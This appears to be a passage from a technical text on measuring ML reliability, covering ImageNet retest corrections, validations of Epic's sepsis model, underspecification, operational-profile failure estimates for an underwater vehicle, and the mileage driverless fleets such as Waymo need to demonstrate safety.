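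where a larger c means that the quality of the unfiltered photographs varies less. For c = 4, the value in their illustration, the unfiltered share is 29% with ten workers and 9% with forty.

They then showed each photograph to forty new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old test set and 80.7% for the new one, so the new photographs were harder. After correcting for this, they estimated that only 3.6 of the original 11.7 points remained unexplained, give or take 1.5. The original data also support their account. When they matched photographs using only five of the ten workers' judgements, the drop grew from 12 points to 14.

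The correction weakens one of the 2019 arguments. Each point of accuracy gained on the old ImageNet test set now corresponds to a gain of 1.01 points on the new one, with a margin of 0.09, so it is no longer clear that newer models lose less. Adaptivity should make newer models lose more, and there is still no sign of that. Some of the remaining 3.6-point drop in accuracy could nevertheless come from adaptivity.

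### More than one right answer

A photograph of a dog in a street may also show a mailbox, and ImageNet has a class for each. If the official label is the dog, the answer "mailbox" counts as an error. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) describes how the old test images were relabelled to accept every plausible label. Some recent models' answers agreed with the new labels more often than the original labels did. Beyond that point, a model may lower its error on the original labels partly by learning the labellers' habits.

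In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) allowed each photograph in both test sets to have more than one valid label. About 48% of the new photographs had several valid labels, compared with 16% of the old ones. Under the usual single-label scoring, the accuracy of the 315 models was about 6 to 14 points lower on the new photographs. When any valid label counted as correct, the drops ranged from 0 to 11 points, and 78 models lost less than one point.

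They conclude that the drop is largely an artefact of scoring. That may go too far, because different teams relabelled the two sets, and a more generous team would find more valid labels. An earlier study they cite examined 1,000 photographs from each set and found a much smaller difference, 34.4% compared with 30.0%. Multiple labels probably explain part of the drop. Their effect may overlap with the one Engstrom and colleagues found, since workers may also hesitate to pick a cluttered photograph.

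Even with these corrections, the classifiers have no single "real" error rate. Neither test set represents a particular use, and a product that sorts holiday photographs would receive a different mixture of easy and hard images from either. To apply a maximum failure rate, somebody would have to specify that mixture and decide whether "mailbox" counts as a failure.

### The cost of tuning on the test set

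A newer experiment measured adaptivity directly, without the complication of new photographs. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five tasks. In each run, they split the data at random, trained one network design with 30 random combinations of settings, and chose the best combination twice, once using development data and once using the test data. The difference between the two test results is the advantage gained by choosing settings on the test data.

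On CIFAR-10, tuning on the test data gave an average advantage of only 0.08 to 0.18 points, depending on the design. In 48% of the runs, both methods chose the same combination, so cheating gained nothing. The advantage was larger on tasks with less data, at 1.0 to 1.6 points for judging whether two sentences have the same meaning. Tuning on the test data left the ranking of designs almost unchanged and never changed which design came first.

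The advantage is smaller than in the example of the twenty networks partly because some settings really are better than others and tend to do best on any data. Networks trained on the same examples also make many of the same mistakes, so thirty of them don't provide thirty independent chances to be lucky. Recht and colleagues had noticed such shared mistakes on CIFAR-10.

Fregonara and colleagues want researchers to report test-set tuning openly and treat it as relatively harmless. Their evidence supports this for rankings, at least for one short random search. They did not test a long series of designs in which each team learns from the last, as happened with ImageNet over a decade. Even a small bias is hard to justify for a safety limit, because a new test set removes it.

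The ImageNet retest also shows how hard it is to collect an equivalent test set years later. A safer plan is to collect a large set at the start, split it at random and lock part of it away. Recht and colleagues describe this as the cleaner experiment, but knew of no such reserve for either collection. (Public test sets for language models have an additional problem, since the questions may end up in the training text.)

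### A sepsis alarm at another hospital

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records in the United States, sells a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic developed the first version from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to the trade publication Healthcare Innovation.

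In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of this version on their own hospital's records. The records covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%.

Medical researchers often measure sepsis prediction models by the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic's model had an AUC of 0.63 in Michigan. Epic had advertised 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

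The researchers also examined what would happen if a score of 6 or more set off an alert.

| | Hospital stays |
|---|---|
| Sepsis, with an alert | 843 |
| Sepsis, no alert | 1,709 |
| No sepsis, with an alert | 6,128 |
| No sepsis, no alert | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases while raising an alert in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of those alerts were correct, so staff would have to evaluate about eight patients to find one with sepsis. If they responded to every high score and looked only for sepsis in the next four hours, they would need 109 evaluations to find one case. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated in time, the group for whom an alarm is most useful.

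Missed cases and false alarms need separate limits, as with the fire alarm described earlier. If both count as failures, the model failed in 20% of stays, while an alarm that never sounds would have failed only in the 7% of stays where the patient had sepsis.

### Why the advertised figure did not carry over

Some of the gap came from the definition of sepsis, since the measured error depended, as with the dog and the mailbox, on whose answer counted as correct. The Michigan team used either public health surveillance criteria or diagnostic codes combined with clinical signs, while Epic had relied on billing codes. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that billing codes alone were imprecise and of little clinical use.

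The first version also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the model's high score could partly reflect the doctor's suspicion. Predictions based on these orders can look accurate on old records without giving anyone an early warning.

Epic disputed the study, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company objected to the low alert threshold and pointed to a study of mortality at the Prisma Health system. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model would then miss more than 67% of sepsis cases. Raising the threshold would also not change the AUC, which takes all thresholds into account.

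The argument about mortality deserves more weight, because an imperfect alarm can still save lives. A before-and-after comparison at a single centre, published in 2023, examined patients who had a score of at least 5 and had not yet received suitable antibiotics. Mortality in this group fell from 24.3% to 15.9% after the hospital introduced the model. Other changes at the hospital could have contributed, and the researchers called for a more rigorous study. Even if the benefit is real, it doesn't show that the advertised accuracy was correct for Michigan.

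Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUCs for the first version ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a comparison of nine hospitals, in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

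A second invented example shows how such a distribution shift affects an alarm. Suppose a model detects 60% of sepsis cases and gives a false alarm for 10% of other patients.

- At a hospital where 70 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, it gives 42 correct alerts and 93 false ones, so 31% are correct.
- At a hospital where 20 of 1,000 have sepsis, it gives 12 correct alerts and 98 false ones, so 11% are correct.
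- Suppose the first hospital also treats many cancer patients whose symptoms resemble sepsis, and false alarms rise to 25% of patients without sepsis. Then only 15% of its alerts are correct.

Under distribution shift, the bound from the original test still holds for the hospitals and years that supplied the records, but it does not apply to a hospital with different patients. Adding a million more records from the original hospitals would make the estimate more precise only for the population those hospitals serve. The remedy is local validation, in which a hospital tests the model on its own recent patients.

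Estimating a detection rate near 60% to within 5 points takes about 370 sepsis cases. If 4% of stays involve sepsis, a hospital would need about 9,000 stays, which would take roughly a month at one the size of Michigan's. A small hospital might need years, and would probably have to pool its data with similar hospitals.

### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis predictor in 2022. It uses a different type of model, and hospitals can adjust it to their own historical records. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

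*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the updated model at four health systems. The team, which included two of the 2021 researchers, collected data on 227,091 hospital encounters after the new version had gone into use, and 7,401 of these involved sepsis. For each health system, they chose the alert threshold that detected 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

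| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to detect 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients with an alert who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The improvement is substantial. On the same patients, the first version had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84, and the new one did better at every site. This time the independent results agree fairly well with Epic's own figures, which ranged from 0.83 to 0.86.

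The thresholds show why each hospital still needs its own test. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have detected fewer than 60% of its cases, and possibly far fewer. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at recognising infections patients arrive with than those that develop in hospital, which are more common at the specialist centres in Michigan and Oregon.

The 60% detection rate leaves out patients who met the sepsis criteria within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because Epic considers scores unreliable at that stage. If those patients count as missed, detection in Michigan falls to about 42%, as the last row of the table shows. Doctors may recognise many of these early cases without an alarm, but a figure for the share of all sepsis cases the alarm itself catches should include them.

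The results also depend on what counts as one test, as they did for the runway sign detector. The table counts each hospital stay as one test. When Wong and colleagues treated each 15-minute score as a prediction about the next four hours, only 2% to 4% of high scores were correct. Silencing repeated alerts for eight hours greatly reduced their number, but most of the remaining alerts were still false.

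The alarm may also have affected the data used to judge it. The study counted a patient as having suspected infection only after staff had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to do both, the patient is more likely to count as a sepsis case, which makes the alert look correct. The number of sepsis diagnoses did not change noticeably after the switch, which suggests the effect was small. A hospital can avoid the problem by calculating scores silently for a few weeks before it shows them to staff.

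By 2026, Epic and its critics largely agreed that its prediction tools should be validated and customised locally. A meta-analysis had found that the tools benefit from both. Epic replied that this matched its advice to customers and that most of the studies concerned its older models, the health journalist Vaidya reported. But all four health systems had adjusted the new model to their own patients, so the good results do not show how it performs without adjustment. Each adjustment also creates a slightly different model, which needs its own test.

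### Equal test errors, different models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a further problem, which arises in the training process rather than the data. They call a process underspecified if it can return many different models with about the same test error. The test then gives no reason to prefer one of them, and small arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that set a network's initial weights, determine which one the developers get.

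Suppose two sepsis models each get 3% of test cases wrong. One relies mainly on the patient's temperature and blood pressure, and the other on whether a nurse has ordered a particular blood test. At the hospital that supplied the data, nurses order the blood test only when a patient looks seriously ill, so the two models nearly always agree. Another hospital orders it for everyone on admission. The first model still gets 3% of cases wrong there, but the second raises an alarm for almost every patient.

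The independent test set gave a correct guarantee for both models at the first hospital, but it could not show which would remain reliable after the move. If the distribution never changed, their failure rates would stay equal, although they might fail on different patients. So underspecification affects the overall failure rate only when the distribution also shifts, and it makes the effect of that shift hard to predict.

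D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural conflict, where the model with the lowest test error must rely on something that will be missing in use. In one study they cite, a skin cancer model relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks may reflect information that isn't in the rest of the picture, so a model that doesn't use them would do worse on the test. Underspecification is more hopeful, because a model that keeps working in new conditions can have a test error as low as one that doesn't.

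To detect the problem, the researchers trained the same type of model several times, changing only details such as the random starting point. The resulting models did about equally well on ordinary test data. The researchers then compared them on stress tests, which measure how a model responds to a particular change. The models' stress-test results differed in every application the researchers studied, including image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. If the changes had simply made the task harder, all the models' scores should have fallen by about the same amount.

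A company that retrains a model with the same program and data, and gets the same test error, might assume that field experience with the old model still applies. These experiments suggest that it may not, which strengthens Salay and colleagues' concern about reusing safety assessments after retraining.

The remedy is to test the model under the changes engineers expect in use. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test, which a hospital could apply to a sepsis model as follows.

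| Stress test | Method | Possible use for a sepsis model |
|---|---|---|
| Stratified | Compare results for different groups within the test data | Patients who arrive with an infection and patients who develop one in hospital |
| Shifted | Measure the average result on data that differ in a known way | Records from a hospital that orders blood tests at different times |
| Contrastive | Change one detail of an input and see whether the response changes as it should | The same patient record with and without an order for antibiotics |

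Stratified tests need many examples because each group requires its own sample. Showing an error rate below 1% in each of ten groups, with a 5% total risk that any result is misleading, takes about 530 failure-free cases per group, or 5,300 in total. Contrastive tests can take less work, since engineers can make many variants of one record, but they show only whether the model depends on a detail, not how often it will fail.

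A team could also train twenty copies of a model and install the one that does best on the stress tests. This is a reasonable way to choose between models with equal test errors. But the stress tests then become development data, so the team needs fresh ones to measure how well the chosen copy handles the same changes.

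## An underwater vehicle: adding up failure rates across the input space

A stress test can measure how often a model fails in one condition, but not how often that condition arises in use. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, combine the two quantities. They divide the possible inputs into small cells and estimate two numbers for each cell i: the share of inputs in use that fall into it, q_i, and the share of those inputs that the classifier gets wrong, e_i. Then

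failure probability = Σ q_i × e_i, summed over all cells.

Their main application is the camera system of a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and cables.

The formula is exact because it only groups the inputs in the definition of failure probability. The hard part is estimating q_i and e_i. Estimating them is manageable for points on a flat square, but for photographs the estimates depend so much on the details of the method that they are hard to use as evidence.

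### Three cells, two sites

Suppose an underwater classifier has only three cells, and engineers test it on 1,000 images from each (these numbers are invented).

| Condition | Errors in 1,000 tests | Share of use, rocky site | Share of use, muddy site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear water | 1 | 90% | 80% |
| Cloudy water | 10 | 9.5% | 17% |
| Stirred-up silt | 600 | 0.5% | 3% |
| **Failure probability** | | **0.49%** | **2.05%** |

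At the rocky site, the sum is 0.90 × 0.1% + 0.095 × 1% + 0.005 × 60%, or 0.49%. The muddy site has a failure probability four times as high, although the network and its test results are the same. With a limit of 1%, the network would pass at the rocky site and fail at the muddy one.

At the rocky site, the network gives the right answer for 99.5% of images overall, yet it gets most of the images taken in silt wrong. Silt is likely when the vehicle is close to the seabed, where a wrong answer could easily lead to a collision. A limit on the average failure rate does not rule out frequent errors in silt, so engineers would need a separate limit for those conditions.

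### Filling in the numbers

Dong and colleagues demonstrate their method on a challenge from the railway company Siemens Mobility. The inputs are points on a square with sides of length 1, and each point belongs to one of two classes, which could stand for red and green traffic lights. The method has four steps.

1. **Choose the cell size.** They find the smallest distance between two recorded points of different classes, which is 0.004013, and make the cells slightly smaller. This gives 250 × 250 cells, each of which should contain only one correct answer.
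2. **Estimate the operational profile.** They place a smooth bump over every recorded point and add up the bumps. The height of the total at a cell's centre, multiplied by the cell's area, gives q_i. Statisticians call this kernel density estimation, and it needs no labels.
3. **Estimate the error in each cell.** They draw random points from the cell, run the classifier on them and count the mistakes. The recorded points in the cell supply the correct answer. If there are none, they use the classifier's own most common answer. If the recorded points disagree, they assume that the classifier is always wrong there.
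4. **Add up the products and their uncertainties.**

Both estimates in a product are uncertain. If they are independent, the variance of the product is

e_i² × Var(q_i) + q_i² × Var(e_i) + Var(q_i) × Var(e_i).

Adding up these variances over all cells and taking the square root gives a standard deviation for the failure probability. The estimate plus 1.96 standard deviations is an upper bound at 97.5% confidence.

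Suppose the engineers' estimate of the share of silt at the rocky site has a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. The failure probability then has a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points and an upper bound of about 0.8%. About 60% of the variance comes from uncertainty about how often silt occurs, and most of the rest comes from the clear-water test, which found only one error. Another thousand test images in silt would hardly reduce the variance, so the engineers would do better to record how often the vehicle encounters silt and to test more in clear water.

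Dong and colleagues also assume that the estimates for different cells are independent, which they admit is hard to justify. Neighbouring cells get their q_i from the same recorded points, so these estimates tend to be too high or too low together. Adding up the variances as if the estimates were independent probably understates the uncertainty in the total.

### Estimates far below the test error

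Dong and colleagues applied the method to the Siemens points and to two artificial datasets.

| Dataset | Ordinary test error | Estimated failure probability | Published upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Sparse artificial data | 8.00% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense artificial data | 0.79% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

The upper bounds are suspiciously close to the estimates. The formula gives these bounds only if the figures published as variances are actually standard deviations. If they are variances, the bound for the Siemens data should be about 0.88%.

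The low estimates are a bigger problem. The method assumes that the recorded data represent future use. If the test points do too, the test error and the estimate measure the same quantity, but they differ by a factor of almost ten for the sparse data. Dong and colleagues take the low error within cells as a sign that the networks are robust, meaning that small changes to an input rarely change the answer.

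A less favourable explanation is that the method misses errors in empty cells. If the classifier gets every point in an empty cell wrong, its most common answer there is also wrong, and the method records no errors. Sparse data leave more cells empty, which fits the pattern in the table. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this step relies on a strong assumption and suggest asking people to label suspicious regions.

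### From points to photographs

Each underwater image has 256 × 256 pixels in three colours, or 196,608 numbers. Even dividing the range of each number in two would produce 2^196,608 cells. Dong and colleagues therefore train a second network to compress each image to eight numbers, and estimate the operational profile from these.

They measure errors in the original images. Around each recorded image they define a ball, the set of images in which every pixel is within a small amount of its original value. Errors inside a ball can be extremely rare. For one handwritten digit, the estimated rate was about 6 in 10^19, too low for ordinary sampling to detect. So they estimate the rate by breaking a rare event into a series of more common ones. If an error requires passing six thresholds, and one in ten samples passes each threshold after reaching the previous one, the error rate is one in a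 million.

Nobody can examine every ball, so the overall failure rate is estimated as an average over randomly chosen recorded images, each weighted by its estimated frequency in use.

*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier version of the method, which instead examined the cells with the highest estimated frequency. For handwritten digits, it gave a failure probability of 10.7% with equal weights and 3.7% with weights based on use. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, the two figures were nearly equal, at 23.8% and 23.4%, because the estimated profile was nearly flat.

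The later version gave an estimate of 0.047% for a digit network with the same training and test errors, 77 times lower than the earlier estimate of 3.7%. The ordinary test error was 2.35%. The two versions used different cell sizes and chose cells differently, so they did not measure exactly the same thing. But an engineer with a limit of 1% would reject the network on the first estimate and accept it on the second.

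The later version also seems to count the operational profile twice. Suppose 90 of 100 recorded images show clear water and 10 show silt, and these proportions match those in use. Choosing images at random then already reflects how often silt occurs. If each clear image also gets nine times the weight of each silt image, silt makes up only about 1% of the average instead of 10%. Extra weights are appropriate when the recorded proportions differ from those in use, but they should correct that difference.

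The digit estimate also seems to include training images, because it used 70,000 balls and the whole collection has 70,000 images, of which 60,000 were for training. A ball around a training image contains near-copies of that image. Testing them shows whether the network is robust near familiar images, but gives little evidence of how it handles a new handwritten digit.

Dong and colleagues are open about several other assumptions that are hard to meet with images.

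- The recorded data should represent future use, but developers often collect similar numbers of examples from each class.
- All inputs in a cell should have the same correct answer, which depends on a distance that engineers can only estimate from existing data.
- Inputs should be spread evenly within a cell, whereas real images vary with things like lighting.

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, adds that two inputs may require different answers even if their pixels differ only slightly. Many changes that matter underwater, such as a cloud of silt, also alter far more pixels than a small ball allows.

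### The vehicle and its safety case

Dong and colleagues simulated a small underwater vehicle in a wave tank with six objects, including an oil barrel, a pipe and the vehicle's docking cage. The vehicle had to follow a route, recognise the objects, keep a safe distance and dock. Its detector, YOLOv3, was trained on images collected in a larger simulated pool.

They analysed how a wrong classification could cause harm. For example, the detector might pass the wrong object type to the obstacle-avoidance software, which might then steer the vehicle too close to a pipe. A fault tree connects this wrong classification to the loss of a safe distance. If engineers know how often that loss is tolerable, they can work backwards to a limit on how often the classifier may be wrong, as Pai did for the runway sign detector.

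The result then becomes part of a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle is safe enough for its task.

1. The vehicle is acceptably safe if it meets all its safety requirements.
2. One requirement limits how often the detector may misclassify an object.
3. The upper bound on the failure probability is below that limit.
4. The bound is credible because the engineers carried out each of the four steps properly and can defend each assumption.

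This structure makes the weak points easy to find. A reviewer who doubts that the recorded images represent the vehicle's future work can challenge that claim directly.

To keep the inputs independent, the safety case counts only the image in which an object first appears. This avoids counting near-identical pictures separately, such as twelve pictures of one runway sign, but it leaves out how the detector performs after that first image. Dong and colleagues do not assess whether the detector can locate objects, find them in time and track them, and leave this to later work.

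They also do not set a numerical limit for the vehicle. They suggest comparing it with human divers and remote operators, but note that there is little data on how well people do this job. The example therefore shows the whole chain of reasoning but leaves open whether this detector is reliable enough.

The experiments did show that the method can help compare ways of training. Training on deliberately disturbed images reduced the vehicle's estimated failure probability, even though the detector's average precision on ordinary test images fell from 0.92 to 0.85. Average precision reflects both missed objects and false detections, and a perfect score is 1. On a real wheeled robot that recognised five signs, the same training lowered average precision from 0.99 to 0.80, and Dong and colleagues concluded that such a large loss could make the detector less reliable overall.

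### Counting conditions in a log

A simpler way to estimate an operational profile is to use a few broad groups and count how often each occurs. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) takes this approach for systems of several language models. It groups inputs by features that predict difficulty, and uses a method for small logs that gives a range instead of a single share. If m of M logged inputs belong to a group, its share lies between

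m / (M + s) and (m + s) / (M + s),

where s sets how much weight the assessor's prior assumptions get. With s = 2, a log of 100 images that includes 3 in silt gives a range of 2.9% to 4.9%. At an error rate of 60% in silt, these images alone would add between 1.8 and 2.9 percentage points to the failure probability. With 300 silt images in a log of 10,000, the range almost disappears. It covers only the choice of prior assumptions, so the assessor must still allow for chance.

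Zhao recommends using logs for common inputs and collecting extra data on rare but important ones. If the frequencies are still unclear, engineers can calculate the failure probability for several plausible profiles, and the results can differ widely. Zhao cites *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. If nine in ten of a user's questions resembled the first test and the rest resembled the second, the error rate would be about 13%, compared with about 41% if the proportions were reversed.

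### Treating all inputs as equally likely

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, argues that nobody can fully describe the distribution of inputs for a system as complex as a self-driving car. Burton therefore substitutes a measured failure rate:

measured failure rate = unacceptable responses / all test inputs.

Only inputs within the assumed operating conditions count. The formula treats them all as equally likely, so it needs no operational profile.

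In the underwater example, the measured failure rate is 611 out of 3,000, or 20.4%, at both sites. This is 42 times the true rate at the rocky site and 10 times the true rate at the muddy one, so a company might reject a network that is good enough. The measured rate can also be too low, because the network would fail on about 54% of images from a vehicle that spends 90% of its time in silt.

If the test inputs are a random sample from use, common conditions appear more often in the test and the simple count of failures gives a fair estimate of the failure rate. Burton therefore advises engineers to choose inputs that reflect the expected distribution. Burton also recommends testing unusual cases, which is a good way to find faults, but each difficult image added tends to raise the measured failure rate even though the vehicle works no worse than before. Engineers can avoid this by recording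 results separately for each condition and weighting them by how often that condition occurs in use, but this again requires the operational profile.

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) repeats the formula and acknowledges that inputs may not be equally likely. It uses the term "assurance gap" for the unknown difference between the estimated failure rate and the rate in operation. A safety argument still needs evidence of how large this gap could be.

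### A separate failure rate for each situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, keep separate results for situations such as "fog at dawn or dusk". They intend the method for field data, including data from shadow mode, in which a component runs in a real vehicle without controlling it. Engineers update the estimate for each situation as new results from it arrive. If the weather is uncertain, they can split a result between situations, for example by counting one failure as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 in dry conditions.

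Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 results in eight situations with known failure rates, and the method recovered those rates. They then applied it to a YOLOv12 detector, using public traffic photographs in which people had marked the pedestrians. The table shows how many pedestrians the detector found.

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
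| All situations together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The estimates start from one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so 5 out of 22 becomes 6 out of 24, or 25%. The uncertainty score is the share of that larger total made up by the two imaginary results.

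The detector missed most of the 22 pedestrians in fog at dawn or dusk, but finding all of them would have raised the overall detection rate only from 65.3% to 65.4%.

The fog result may already justify improving the detector, though Herd and colleagues mainly treat it as a reason to collect more data or restrict use. If the 22 pedestrians count as independent tests, a 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is about 8% to 45%, well below the overall rate. The evidence would be weaker if many of them appeared in the same few photographs.

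The method can also combine the situations into one overall estimate. For pedestrians, this estimate has the same detection rate as the simple total, but its uncertainty score is 21 times as high. Herd and colleagues consider this more honest, though the score is still only 0.0017. The separate results are more useful, because the combined rate hides the fog problem as much as the simple total does.

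Those results depend on labelling the situation correctly. If just 1% of the clear daytime cases were wrongly labelled as fog at dawn or dusk, the estimated detection rate there would rise from 25% to about 51%. Under Herd and colleagues' formula, the uncertainty score would also fall from 0.083 to 0.030. This suggests that such mistakes can lead to overconfidence, although Herd and colleagues tested them and concluded that they do not.

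Mistakes are also harder to find in field data than in the public photographs, because when a detector misses a pedestrian in shadow mode, its log shows nothing unusual. Another sensor or a person has to notice the mistake, and fog may make that harder too.

The number of situations also grows quickly as conditions are added. Ten conditions with three possible values each produce 59,049 combinations, more than twice the number of pedestrians in the whole test. Most estimates would then be based mostly on the two imaginary results. Herd and colleagues suggest arranging situations in a hierarchy to deal with this, but have not yet tried it.

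## Driverless cars: how much failure-free driving is enough

A company that runs driverless taxis can measure how often its cars crash by dividing the number of crashes by the miles driven. It does not need separate failure rates for fog, rain and darkness, because the overall rate already weights each condition by its share of those miles. But serious crashes are rare, and engineers long doubted that anyone could drive far enough to learn much from them.

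Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. This is enough to show that they have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas, but not to establish how often they kill someone. It is also weaker evidence of how safe the cars will be with the next software version or in the next city.

### The objection from the 1990s

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered programs that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour missions. Such a program runs for an average of 10 billion hours, or about 1.1 million years, between failures. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

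Repairing faults during testing does not help enough. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which removing six faults had cut a program's probability of failure per input from 98% to 0.08%. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Faults that often cause failures show up early, so those that remain rarely cause them. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

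Littlewood and Strigini also looked at other evidence, such as a good development process, mathematical proofs and experience with similar products. They concluded that even combined, this evidence could not support the most extreme requirements. If a system needs a median time to failure of a million hours and the tests last a thousand hours, an assessor essentially has to believe that the system meets the requirement before testing starts.

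Driving is a less extreme case. Americans drive about 92 million miles for each road death. At 25 miles per hour, that is one death per 3.7 million hours, which falls within the range that Butler and Finelli call moderate reliability. A taxi fleet also collects experience on many cars at once. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini look back at their earlier paper and object to readers who had taken a fixed numerical limit from it. The reliability that engineers can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much evidence they can collect.

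### From 275 million miles to 11 billion

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the zero-failure rule to driverless cars. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

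A good fleet could easily fail this test. If its true death rate were half the human rate, it would have only a 22% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated the miles needed when some deaths occur. If H is the human rate and λ is the fleet's true rate, the fleet needs about

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

miles. The two constants correspond to 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. For a fleet that is 20% safer than human drivers, n is 11.3 billion miles, or about 520 years for the hundred cars.

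| What the miles should show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| No worse than human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| An improvement of 20% over human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

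Larger improvements take far fewer miles to show. For a fleet with 80% fewer deaths, about 580 million miles would be enough. Human drivers would average 6.3 deaths over that distance, so a fleet with two or fewer would pass, and this fleet would have an 87% chance of doing so. (This figure comes from an exact calculation, because the formula is unreliable for so few deaths.)

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before releasing their cars. Waymo's record does not refute this, because nearly all of its driverless miles came after the company had used other evidence to decide that the cars were ready for the road. The fleet has since shown how much developers can learn after release. Its mileage now exceeds every figure in the columns for injuries and crashes, but none in the column for deaths.

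### Waymo's crash record

Waymo compares its crashes with those that human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same areas. It includes every crash in which its car hit something or was hit, whoever was at fault, and classifies each crash by the worst injury to anyone involved. The counts below follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences.

| Outcome | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
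|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The intervals treat the human figures as exact and the crashes as independent. Waymo's own method also allows for chance in the human data, but this makes little difference because human drivers cover billions of miles in these cities.

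Chance therefore cannot plausibly explain any of the three reductions. The serious-injury figure is less precise because it depends on three crashes, and three more would lower the reduction to 90%. Waymo's figures to December 2025, after 170.7 million miles, also imply three serious crashes. So the next 100 million miles added none, although human drivers would have had about 20. This is an impressive result, but it could still change, because Waymo takes the severity of crashes from police reports and lists a case as "unknown" until it obtains one.

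### Which human drivers?

The choice of benchmark affects the result more than chance does. Waymo has 67 injury crashes per 100 million miles, which is 82% below its local benchmark of 377 but only 13% below the national figure of 77 injuries that Kalra and Paddock used.

Several differences explain the gap. The national figure includes motorways and rural roads, which have relatively few crashes per mile, while Waymo's comparison covers only city streets. The national figure also counts injured people, while Waymo counts vehicles in injury crashes. A collision between two human drivers adds two vehicles to the human count, but a collision between a Waymo car and a human driver usually adds only one to Waymo's. American police recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022, so comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with human crashes would make human drivers look nearly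 twice as safe as they are.

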